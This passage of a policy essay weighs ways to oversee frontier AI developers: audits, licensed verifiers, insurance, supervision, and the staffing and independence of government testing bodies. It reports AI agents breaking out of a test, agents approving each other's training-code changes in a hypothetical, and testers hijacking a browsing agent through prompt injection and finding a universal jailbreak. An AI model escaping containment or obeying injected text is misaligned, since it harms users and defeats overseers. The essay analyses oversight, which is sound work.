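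A public body could copy the Gujarat scheme fairly closely. It would keep a list of qualified auditors, draw one at random for each developer, pay the auditors from a fund the developers pay into, and hire a second team to repeat some of the work. If a level 2 audit costs $1 million and repeating a fifth of it costs $200,000, auditing all six signatories would cost about $7.2 million a year. Each of them could easily afford its share even if the true cost were several times higher.

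The main objection is that this gives one government body a lot of power over AI companies. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly to avoid concentrating oversight in a single institution. After the events of June, a developer might well fear that officials would send a hostile auditor to a company they disliked. A random draw would prevent officials from doing so directly, though they could still influence who got onto the list.

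The list might also be very short. Many people with the right skills own shares in a frontier developer or have recently worked for one. If only three firms qualify and two have conflicts of interest, a random draw can only select the third.

### Licensed verification organisations

Another proposal would keep the market for auditors but require them to be licensed. The state would set the safety outcomes, and private verification organisations would compete to certify that developers achieve them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" and Dean Ball's "private governance". The nonprofit Fathom has turned Ball's version into model legislation.

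Connecticut has gone furthest, with a law enacted in spring 2026 that creates a pilot in which the state may approve up to five of these organisations. A company they certify will have some help in court if it is sued. A California bill that would have offered developers protection from liability failed, and Virginia has asked a commission to study the idea. At the federal level, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have made the largest developers hire licensed verifiers.

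Supporters argue that private specialists understand AI better than an agency does and can update their standards faster. Most people with that expertise now work for the developers. Fortune (2026) published the argument that legally requiring verification would draw engineers and security researchers into a profession outside those companies.

Under licensing, developers would typically still choose and pay the organisation that certifies them. Competition could reward leniency, since a developer can take its business to whichever licensed verifier demands the least. The state could threaten to withdraw licences, but Gujarat could already strike off its auditors, and they filed false reports anyway. A licence seems likely to help only if somebody regularly repeats the verifiers' work.

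Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" to do this, modelled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. The new body would set standards, inspect audits and revoke accreditation. This would provide much of what was missing in Gujarat, although developers would still choose their verifiers.

### Mandatory insurance

The essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI proposes that developers carry liability insurance instead. A developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but the insurer would have its own reason to examine the developer properly, because it would have to pay for some of the damage if it overlooked a danger.

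Insurers also gain by making their customers safer. LawAI gives the example of car insurers, which monitor how people drive and have paid for research on headlights. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* cites a fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. Like the commentary on the accord, the Transformer article comes from people with a commercial interest in the subject, since its authors work for the AI Underwriting Company.

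Requiring companies to carry insurance can constrain them powerfully. Nearly all major oil ports refuse tankers without liability cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how ships carrying Iranian oil could not unload once they lost access to that cover, and Iran's exports collapsed. If a law barred uninsured developers from releasing models, an insurer's refusal to cover a developer could stop a launch almost as effectively as an official's refusal to approve it.

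Insurers are trying to limit their exposure to AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer considers the technology too much of a "black box". According to CSIS, insurers can't see their clients' models or controls well enough to set a price, and cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. Mandatory insurance might force developers to reveal more about their models and controls, but it could also halt releases for reasons that have little to do with safety. Competition might also weaken insurers' scrutiny, since insurers in other industries have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers.

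The main objection is that insurers have too little reason to reward safeguards against the largest disasters, because their losses are capped. Suppose Thornbury must carry $1 billion of insurance, and a safeguard costing $20 million a year would cut the annual chance of a $500 billion catastrophe by half a percentage point. The safeguard would be worth $2.5 billion a year to the public but only $5 million to the insurer, which never pays more than $1 billion. The insurer therefore wouldn't offer a discount large enough to cover the safeguard's cost.

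One way to increase coverage is to sell part of the risk to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes doing this with catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return for taking on the risk of extreme losses. The bonds would bring in more money and give more people a reason to study the risk, but they wouldn't provide $500 billion in coverage, and they couldn't cover an event that killed the investors.

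*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) accepts that nobody could hold a developer or its insurer accountable after a harm too large to insure. It proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers fees in advance, which would help pay for safety research. To set those fees, the government would need to estimate the risk without a history of claims.

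## Do officials know enough to oversee frontier AI?

A government needs officials who can tell a dangerous model from a safe one if it wants to charge developers for the risks they create, license their auditors or block a release. Critics doubt that governments can find and keep such officials. Few legislators or civil servants have ever trained a model or tried to break one. Developers hold most of the relevant facts and guard them from rivals. An agency may take a year to learn how to test one generation of models, and by then the developers' staff are using the next. Developers can also offer officials who do become experts several times their government salary.

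These problems make each other worse. An agency without its own experts has to ask the companies what to worry about and accept their answers. It may approve a dangerous model because it can't recognise the danger, or ban a harmless one because someone influential asked it to. If officials decide this way, giving them more power will mostly increase the harm their mistakes cause.

The objection combines three problems that need different remedies. Officials may not understand general points, such as why a model that passes a test may still be unsafe. They may lack access to particular facts, such as what an unreleased model can do. Or they may know enough but lack the freedom to act on it or tell anyone. Hiring helps with understanding and legal powers help with access, but neither does much to help an expert whose superiors want them to stay silent.

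### Money, staff and pay

Three government bodies do most of the official work on frontier models in the West: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Britain's AI Security Institute and the European Commission's AI Office. CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department.

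| | American centre | British institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | About $15 million in 2026, including a loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million a year | €46.5 million, by a 2025 estimate |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | Over 100 technical staff; about 250 people in all in August 2025 | 145, of whom 72 work on safety or compliance |
| Pay | Up to $195,200 on the ordinary federal scale | Above normal civil service rates | $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025 advertisements |
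| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory since August 2026 for models the AI Act covers |
| Power to give developers orders | None | None | Can require fixes or withdrawal |

The British funding figure is inferred from two comparisons. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American centre's $10 million from Congress at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts the loan and puts British funding at almost six times the American total.

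IFP, an American think tank, estimates that the centre would need $26 million a year for basic testing and $84 million for everything the Trump administration has assigned to it. Before Mythos Preview appeared, the president asked for $27 million for 2027. A bill in the House Science Committee would authorise $20 million. Transformer reports that a procedural rule kept members from proposing more.

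The federal government pays AI specialists much less than companies do. According to FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the cap on most federal salaries, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. If the cap is $195,200, those salaries are about $390,000 and at least $976,000. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) concludes that keeping hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive and probably impossible under existing pay ceilings.

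The ceilings are real, but whether to spend the money is a matter of priorities. Three hundred researchers at $976,000 each would cost $293 million a year, which by IFP's figures the American military spends in about three hours.

Some experts also accept less money to work in government. Paul Christiano, the American centre's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind. At the end of September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six technical and partnership teams, none of which was hiring. At that point a lack of openings kept the centre small, rather than higher salaries elsewhere.

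The EU has had more trouble recruiting. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that candidates took other jobs while they waited months for an answer, and that the office could hire only EU citizens. The British institute can employ people of nearly any nationality in many technical roles, and at least two of the AI Office's staff left to join it that year.

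Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, counts 38 people on the AI Office's safety team and 34 on its compliance team. If all 72 watched only the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, there would be eight per company. That isn't hopeless, given that METR has six people inside Anthropic. But the office has well over a hundred other responsibilities, and one member of the European Parliament wanted at least 200 people on those two teams. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget.

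### What the testers found

Officials' tests of frontier models have found a good deal that the developers didn't already know, so officials know enough to test them. By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to the Miami Herald. DSIT, the British department that runs the AI Security Institute, says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

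In one case, officials understood part of an AI product better than the people who had built it. OpenAI said in September 2025 that researchers at the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a web browser. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other defences. The researchers then combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent through text it reads, and took control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

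The same month, Anthropic reported that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many forbidden requests. The company redesigned the affected safeguards because patching a single prompt would have left the underlying weakness in place.

Both examples come from the companies, which prefer to describe flaws they fixed. These were also flaws a developer would want to fix anyway, because customers don't want criminals to hijack their accounts. It is harder to find a case in which official testers persuaded a developer to give up something it valued.

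More recent results are less complete. Transformer points out that the documents released with GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that British testers found and none from the American centre. The lists don't prove that the developers fixed every flaw. The American centre may also have reported flaws privately, so the lists are weak evidence that its staff are less skilled.

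Some flaws cannot be fully fixed, because a developer cannot repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) quotes a preliminary finding by the American and British testers that the guardrails on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did "not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development".

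Testing also costs more as models improve. An agent may fail to break into a network after an hour of computing time but succeed after a week. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises the British institute's advice to read every cyber result alongside the computing budget used. This makes even IFP's larger plan look underfunded, because its method leaves less than $6 million of the $84 million for computing. An agency with excellent staff could still wrongly report that a model is harmless because it couldn't afford enough computing to discover the danger.

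### When experts can't speak freely

The American centre's greatest weakness in 2026 was its lack of independence. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that he was removed because officials had discovered he used to work at Anthropic. Axios reported that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July and that the head of NIST became acting director.

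Burns's removal illustrates a problem any government would face. Someone who understands frontier models well has probably worked for a company that makes them, so barring former employees would exclude most of the best candidates. A government can manage the conflict of interest by requiring the person to sell any shares and stay out of decisions about the former employer. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI and also advises the prime minister.

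In May the centre announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). Later that month the Commerce Department removed details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation. In June administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented Trump's executive order, though it could keep testing and share results inside the government, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal.

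The objections came from both parties. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026), and Khanna, a Democrat, demanded the reasons for the restriction in August.

The centre still published some work. NIST's website lists later guidance from the centre on handling incidents during training, and assessments of two models that the Chinese company Z.ai released after the June order. All the models named in these later entries are Chinese. Americans can therefore learn more from their government about the weaknesses of Z.ai's models than about those of OpenAI's, which far more of them use.

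The missing reports would help in judging the June shutdown of Fable 5. Jeffrey Kessler and Anthropic both cited the centre's work, Kessler to justify the decision and Anthropic to dispute it. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but that its findings had little influence on a struggle between presidential advisers and business leaders. All three accounts might be partly true, but a published evaluation would show which is misleading.

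In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to its science and cyber directors. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. On 8 November, the Associated Press story carried by ABC News cited two unnamed former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

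Critics fear political staff will soften findings to please the industry. Supporters think the move could bring the centre more prominence and money. The supporters have a point, since the centre had little influence in June, when it was further from the president. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* also advertises the British institute's "direct lines to No. 10", which seem to help it. But the British institute publishes its findings. Closeness to power is more dangerous when an agency can't publish an inconvenient result and its director can lose the job within a week.

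For British testers, the problem is that another government can obstruct their access. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from them until American officials had finished their own review. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. A senior official said one reason for the request was that "they're American companies". The administration also wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

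That second reason is sensible if a model can find unknown flaws in American software and the review is short. But the delay has a drawback, because the British have more testers and have found flaws that others missed. Britain could not insist on earlier access because its access depends entirely on the companies' consent.

European officials have the strongest legal position and may feel the most diplomatic pressure. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a separate competition law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences. An official who finds a serious fault in an American model will know that a penalty could start a trade dispute.

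### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

People who are hopeful about oversight assume that officials who learn the facts will act on them. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *How Research Affects Policy*, using two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities.

In the first experiment, the researchers offered mayors and other officials the results of studies on programmes for young children. The officials were willing to pay for the results and changed their beliefs after seeing them. They also valued large studies more than small ones. This counts against the idea that politicians ignore evidence or can't judge its quality.

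The second experiment measured what officials did. In 1,818 municipalities, the researchers randomly chose which mayors to invite to a short session about reminder letters for taxpayers, which are cheap and which earlier studies had found to increase payment. More than a year later, they asked each municipality whether it sent such letters. Informing a mayor raised the probability that the municipality did so by 10 percentage points, from about a third.

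That is a large effect for one short meeting, and because the mayors were selected at random, it can't be explained by some being keener than others. Of every hundred mayors who learned about the letters, about ten adopted them as a result. Most either used them already or still did not adopt them.

The Brazilian decision was easier than a decision about frontier AI. The letters cost little and brought in money the mayor could spend, they didn't need anyone else's permission, and no industry lobbied against them. The researchers could point to trials in which the letters had worked. An official who wants to delay a model needs other officials to agree, can't cite a trial showing that the delay will prevent a catastrophe, and faces a company that may lose hundreds of millions of dollars. A briefing on AI policy could easily have an effect much smaller than 10 points.

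It could occasionally be larger too, because a few people make the important decisions and a single demonstration can reach all of them. Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview helped turn the White House towards testing, and Amazon's warning helped take Fable 5 off the market. In both cases the information came from a company with a commercial interest in the result, whereas the Brazilian mayors heard from researchers who had nothing to gain from the letters. Officials can get similarly disinterested information about AI only if they have their own testers or outside experts whom developers don't pay.

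### Supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills accepts that companies know more than officials and proposes supervision, a form of regulation designed for that situation. Supervisors have strong powers to gather information and discretion to act on it. Bank supervisors, for example, read internal documents, interview staff and review new products, and can require changes without first proving that the bank broke a specific rule.

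Suppose the law requires Thornbury, the invented company with revenue of $100 million a day, to hold a licence and accept supervision if it trains models above a certain size. Thornbury regularly reports to its supervisors what it is training and what its safety tests found. In April the supervisors notice that AI agents have begun to approve one another's changes to the training code. No rule forbids this, because legislators didn't foresee it. The supervisors interview engineers, sit in on a meeting and ask Thornbury to have people check a sample of the changes. If it refuses, they can delay its next release or, in an extreme case, revoke its licence.

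This arrangement gives officials a legal right of access, including to models that Thornbury never plans to sell. Officials also learn what normal test results look like by reading the developer's results every week. At first they might only pass good practices from one company to another, then use their stronger powers once they know more. Supervision can therefore begin before officials are experts, which answers much of the objection that technology changes too fast for agencies to learn.

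The EU has parts of such a system. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the AI Office's power to test a model extends to its source code. The office can also hold a structured dialogue with the company and make the company's promises legally binding. The maximum fine for withholding information or access is 1 per cent of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher. For Thornbury, 1 per cent would be $365 million, whereas it would face no direct penalty for refusing a request from the American centre.

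In the abstract of the underlying paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can meet the goal, where the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could actually succeed. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. In the United States, the last condition is doubtful, because an agency that changes its leader three times in three months and can't recruit would struggle to supervise even one developer.

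### Borrowing experts

Governments can get some expertise without matching industry pay for a whole career. The Institute for Law & AI recommends preparing to bring in outside specialists quickly during a crisis, because normal federal hiring takes months and the most up-to-date knowledge is usually outside government. Agencies can also borrow staff from each other or from universities and nonprofits. IFP regards such loans as stopgaps that could not sustain even its smaller version of the American centre.

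FAS proposes a larger alternative, a national AI laboratory that the government would fund and an outside organisation would run, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. It could pay more than the civil service and let researchers publish. Recent laboratories of this kind took about 18 months to set up, long enough for the models a new laboratory was meant to study to become obsolete. The government would therefore have to fund the laboratory for its general ability to learn quickly.

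Outside experts still need a way to reach someone who can act. Under the EU's law, a Scientific Panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk, which can trigger an evaluation of the model. The office may appoint panel members to carry it out. However, Christoph warns that few independent people are qualified to assess frontier models.

Legislators and researchers could also work together earlier. Usually researchers publish a result, a think tank summarises it and a legislator's staff read the summary, so researchers seldom hear what the legislator needed to measure. For example, California's and New York's rules on internal use include the word "extensively" without defining it. If legislators had asked researchers for a practical measure while drafting, the researchers might have suggested computing time or the share of code that agents write,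 and explained how a company could manipulate each one. Regular contact wouldn't remove political disagreement, but it could keep some terms that nobody knows how to apply out of the law.

### The risk of discretion

A supervisor with the discretion to respond to an unexpected danger can also use it to favour a friend or punish a critic. In August 2026 Senator Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues complained about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards for judging a model's risk to national security (Senator Warner's office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)). Their complaint concerned the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI, and a framework that the administration had kept unpublished. In June officials had used the kind of discretion Wills describes, but without the routine access to the companies and long acquaintance with them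 that are supposed to inform it.

A legislature could limit the abuse without replacing judgement with fixed rules, which may themselves be wrong. It could give the agency's director a fixed term, require written reasons for every delay, make each delay expire unless officials renew it, and let the company appeal to a court that can read classified evidence. Officials could publish the reasons once the developer had fixed the flaw. These protections would slow the agency somewhat, so it would need a temporary emergency power for when waiting a week might be dangerous.

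Wills names other risks, such as supervisors expanding into areas that other regulators handle better, and spies targeting an agency that holds several companies' secrets. He is particularly worried about regulatory capture because AI companies pay more than the agency would, so a supervisor who hopes to work for Thornbury has a reason to be lenient with it.

Governments usually guard against this kind of capture by making officials wait before they join a company they supervised. A senior researcher who could earn $976,000 in industry but stays in government at $195,200 during a one-year wait would lose about $780,000. The rule would discourage some supervisors from going easy on a future employer, but it would also discourage some people from becoming supervisors. The government could pay officials more during the wait, but current federal pay limits would let it cover only a small part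 of the loss.

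## Can badly designed rules do more harm than good?

Even well-informed officials can do damage if legislators give them a bad rule to enforce. Matthew Barnett expected governments to regulate AI without much prompting, and worried more about hasty rules than about a lack of rules. He goes further in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, arguing that societies tend to regulate technology too heavily and that campaigning for more AI rules would probably make this worse.

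Bad rules do harm in at least four ways. Some fail to change the conduct that legislators were targeting, so people spend money on compliance and get little except a false sense of safety. Some punish useful work along with the harmful kind. Others rely on a measurement that stops tracking the danger, or impose costs that large companies hardly notice and small ones can't afford.

### Hiring software in New York

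Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to hire an independent auditor every year if they use certain software to choose among job applicants. The auditor checks whether the software favours applicants of one race or sex. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices from 13 (about 3 per cent). *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports 116 audits, found in a search that lasted more than a year. These covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, although an industry report found that over 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants.

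The low numbers don't prove that employers broke the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. So two employers can use the same product and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer ignored the law, decided it was exempt, or doesn't use such software at all. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

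Employers also have a reason not to look for bias. The fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while an audit that revealed discrimination could lead to a much more expensive lawsuit. The law also only requires employers to report the figures and doesn't set a limit on bias.

The figures that employers did publish looked good. If 50 of 100 male applicants advance and 40 of 100 female applicants do, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8 (40 per cent divided by 50 per cent). American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 per cent of the ratios were above 0.8. But employers with worse results could have chosen not to publish them, and missing data can also hide a problem. If another 20 women in the example had applied without stating their sex and none had advanced, the true ratio would be 0.67.

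Enforcement was also weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the state comptroller. The city agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same documents. The staff also found that 75 per cent of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

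The law probably wasted effort more than it caused harm. It may have given applicants false comfort, since some early news reports said it made companies prove their software wasn't racist or sexist. Nobody can tell whether discrimination has fallen. Frontier AI laws can fail in much the same way. California's reporting rules didn't cover OpenAI's Hugging Face hack because they define an incident narrowly.

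### Breaking a digital lock

*My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Barnett, 2023) uses the Digital Millennium Copyright Act as an example of a bad technology law. Congress passed the act in 1998 with strong support from both parties. One clause forbids people to bypass the technical locks on copyrighted work, even if they don't infringe anyone's copyright. Barnett cites the argument that this clause discouraged research on cryptography and made infrastructure less secure, but had only a minor effect on piracy.

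*Unintended Consequences*, a report by the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, collects cases involving the Digital Millennium Copyright Act up to 2010. In one, a music-industry group publicly challenged experts in 2000 to remove its digital watermarks. Edward Felten of Princeton and his colleagues succeeded, but when they tried to present the results, the group threatened them with liability under the act. They withdrew their paper and published part of the research only after going to court.

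In a later case, Alex Halderman, then a graduate student at Princeton, discovered security flaws in the copy protection on dozens of Sony-BMG music titles. He delayed publishing for several weeks while he consulted lawyers, and millions of customers remained exposed in the meantime.

EFF campaigns against the clause and picked cases that support its position. Companies often dropped their threats after bad publicity, and the list can't show how much piracy the clause prevented. The list does show convincingly how the clause causes harm. Pirates and security researchers both break locks, but a ban deters researchers more because they publish under their own names and have employers who worry about lawsuits.

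A legislature could easily repeat the mistake with AI. After the Fable 5 jailbreak, for example, it might have banned bypassing a model's safeguards. Criminals would have ignored the ban, while an academic who found a dangerous flaw would have sought legal advice before reporting it to the developer.

Some researchers already feared that the 1998 clause covered their work on AI. In 2024 the US Copyright Office considered a request to exempt research on whether AI systems are trustworthy. NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency, expressed support for such research in *Advancing innovation software enabled world*. The Copyright Office refused the request, and IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an official explaining that the research was "not within the scope" of the clause. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's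 *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* calls this reasoning good news because the office had clarified, 26 years after the act passed, that common AI research techniques don't by themselves break the law.

### Counting computation

Legislators who want to regulate only powerful AI need a way to identify it. Many have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's vetoed SB 1047 set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and SB 53 uses the same one.

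Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who held workshops on the subject in 2023, saw good reasons to count compute. Officials can measure it fairly easily, it had tracked capability well, and its high cost automatically exempts small developers. But Toner and Fist doubted it would be enough on its own, and compared it to the American rule requiring banks to report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large payments into smaller ones.

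Training computation began to lose its value as a measure within about a year. In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before answering and does better when it has more time to think. A training threshold doesn't count the computation a model uses each time it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold.

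The compute threshold also largely fails to account for copying. Suppose Calder, the invented company, trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the threshold. A rival then uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, to train a smaller model on answers from Calder's model. The rival's model may acquire much of the same ability without triggering the law. Even if producing the answers took another 10²⁵ operations and officials counted those too, the total would be less than a third of the threshold. Officials could also count the compute used to train Calder's model, but then they would need to decide how many copied answers a model must be trained on to count as a copy.

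Ball and Ramakrishnan list more questions like this. A developer may restart a failed training run, or let a model keep learning after release. It may also use a powerful model to invent a more efficient design, then train the next model for much less. A count for one model also doesn't reflect how many copies work together, as about 700 agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. As computation gets cheaper, ordinary models will cross a threshold meant for exceptional ones. To prevent this, California's legislators amended SB 1047 to cover only models whose training compute cost at least $100 million.

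For now, a threshold still covers the largest models at the frontier. It fails more seriously just behind the frontier, where a cheap copy of one of those models can have dangerous abilities and still fall entirely outside the rule.

A law could instead cover any model that shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to test for such abilities, much as New York's employers have a reason not to look for bias.

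### Costs that small companies can't absorb

The cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost $300,000, which the invented company Thornbury takes in as revenue every few minutes. The same audit would cost a start-up with $6 million in annual revenue 5 per cent of that revenue.

Rules about how people use AI can spread such costs widely. Texas legislators considered HB 1709 until March 2025. The bill would have required plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans or other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that, read literally, it could have covered a company that merely advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A judge might have rejected that reading, and the bill exempted small businesses, but a medium-sized company without in-house lawyers might still have avoided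 AI.

Existing frontier AI laws mostly avoid this problem. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the complaint that it crushes start-ups is weak.

Requiring a licence to train powerful models, or banning the publication of weights, would protect incumbents far more than paperwork does. Either rule could leave a few companies supplying models to everyone else, and a flaw in one model would then affect every product built on it. Established companies may also use a rule in ways lawmakers never intended. EFF reports that manufacturers used the copyright clause against competitors in printer cartridges and garage-door openers.

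### Capture or sincere support?

Industry can capture a rule by weakening it or by making it too burdensome for rivals. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research finding that lobbying shaped New York's definition of hiring software and helped keep disability, age and pregnancy out of the required audits. Employers can use that definition to exempt themselves, so the lobbying seems to have done lasting damage.

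Much of the AI industry's visible lobbying in 2026 opposed regulation, including the campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, David Sacks and others against the first version of Trump's June order.

Companies and investors also spent heavily on the midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Hashim and Irwin later reported that Leading the Future had suffered setbacks while groups favouring safety rules gained ground. Because AI money supports both sides, no single company can easily capture Congress, but legislators on either side may be indebted to an AI company.

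In November Sacks called Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture". The accusation is plausible, because Anthropic is one of the leading developers and already has some of the evaluators and procedures that the law would require of others. Sacks's view calls for some caution because he had helped to weaken the June order, but it could still be right.

The plan's details would be more informative than anyone's stated motives. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Suppose Calder finishes such a model on 1 March and its closest rival finishes an equally good one on 1 June. If both must wait 90 days, Calder can start using its model for research on 30 May and the rival on 30 August, so Calder keeps its three-month lead. If the wait applies only to models stronger than any already in use, Calder still starts on 30 May,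 but the rival can start on 1 June, which cuts Calder's lead to two days.

A leader that supported the second version would be giving up something valuable, which would be good evidence of sincerity. Legislators could also ask whether a company:

- follows the rule before the law requires it to;
- accepts inspectors it can't choose or dismiss;
- supports exemptions for smaller competitors;
- asks for the same things in private meetings as in public.

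Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait but recommends a much longer one for everybody. OpenAI opposed SB 53 but later asked California to strengthen it. The company may have learned from the Hugging Face hack, or it may have wanted to repair its reputation.

Supporters of a rule can have mixed motives, and a rule that benefits them may still be good. Legislators mainly need to know whether they could get the same safety with less harm to competition.

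### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They oppose most attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, such as licences to build it or bans on open weights. They first made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and developed it in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), both published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

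Some critics argue that restrictions on who can have AI are brittle because they depend on a single barrier. The methods for building capable models are widely known and training costs keep falling, so a government would have to make its controls steadily harsher to keep them working. If someone then leaked a model or found a much cheaper way to train one, a society that had relied on the barrier would be unprepared.

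Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen the places where an attack would do damage. Schools, hospitals and power companies could get help finding and fixing flaws in their software. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully, which would help against biological attacks whether or not the attacker used AI.

They also support some regulation, including transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. They call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one, so their argument is no reason to oppose a law like SB 53.

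The history of encryption supports Kapoor and Narayanan. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a back door for officials in every system, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations removed most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Security researchers have also had free tools for years, which find software flaws on a scale no person could match, and defenders learned to use them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions weren't painless and that attackers had the advantage for a time.

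They hold interventions to a higher standard when they respond to anticipated harm, burden people who aren't directly responsible for it, or bypass the normal process of government. They were writing before the June controls on Fable 5, which had all three features. Commerce acted because it feared an attack, burdened Anthropic and its customers, and used a private letter instead of a public rule.

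Resilience is less convincing as protection against a model that acts against its own developer. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, partly because an AI system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. But OpenAI's agents broke out during a test, before anyone had decided to trust them. The damage was limited and OpenAI improved its safeguards, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect engineers to deal with such problems. A more capable model might do serious damage before engineers could improve the safeguards.

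They also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. This principle can also support restrictions, because a developer that trains a risky model imposes the risk on people who may reasonably reject its belief that the model is safe.

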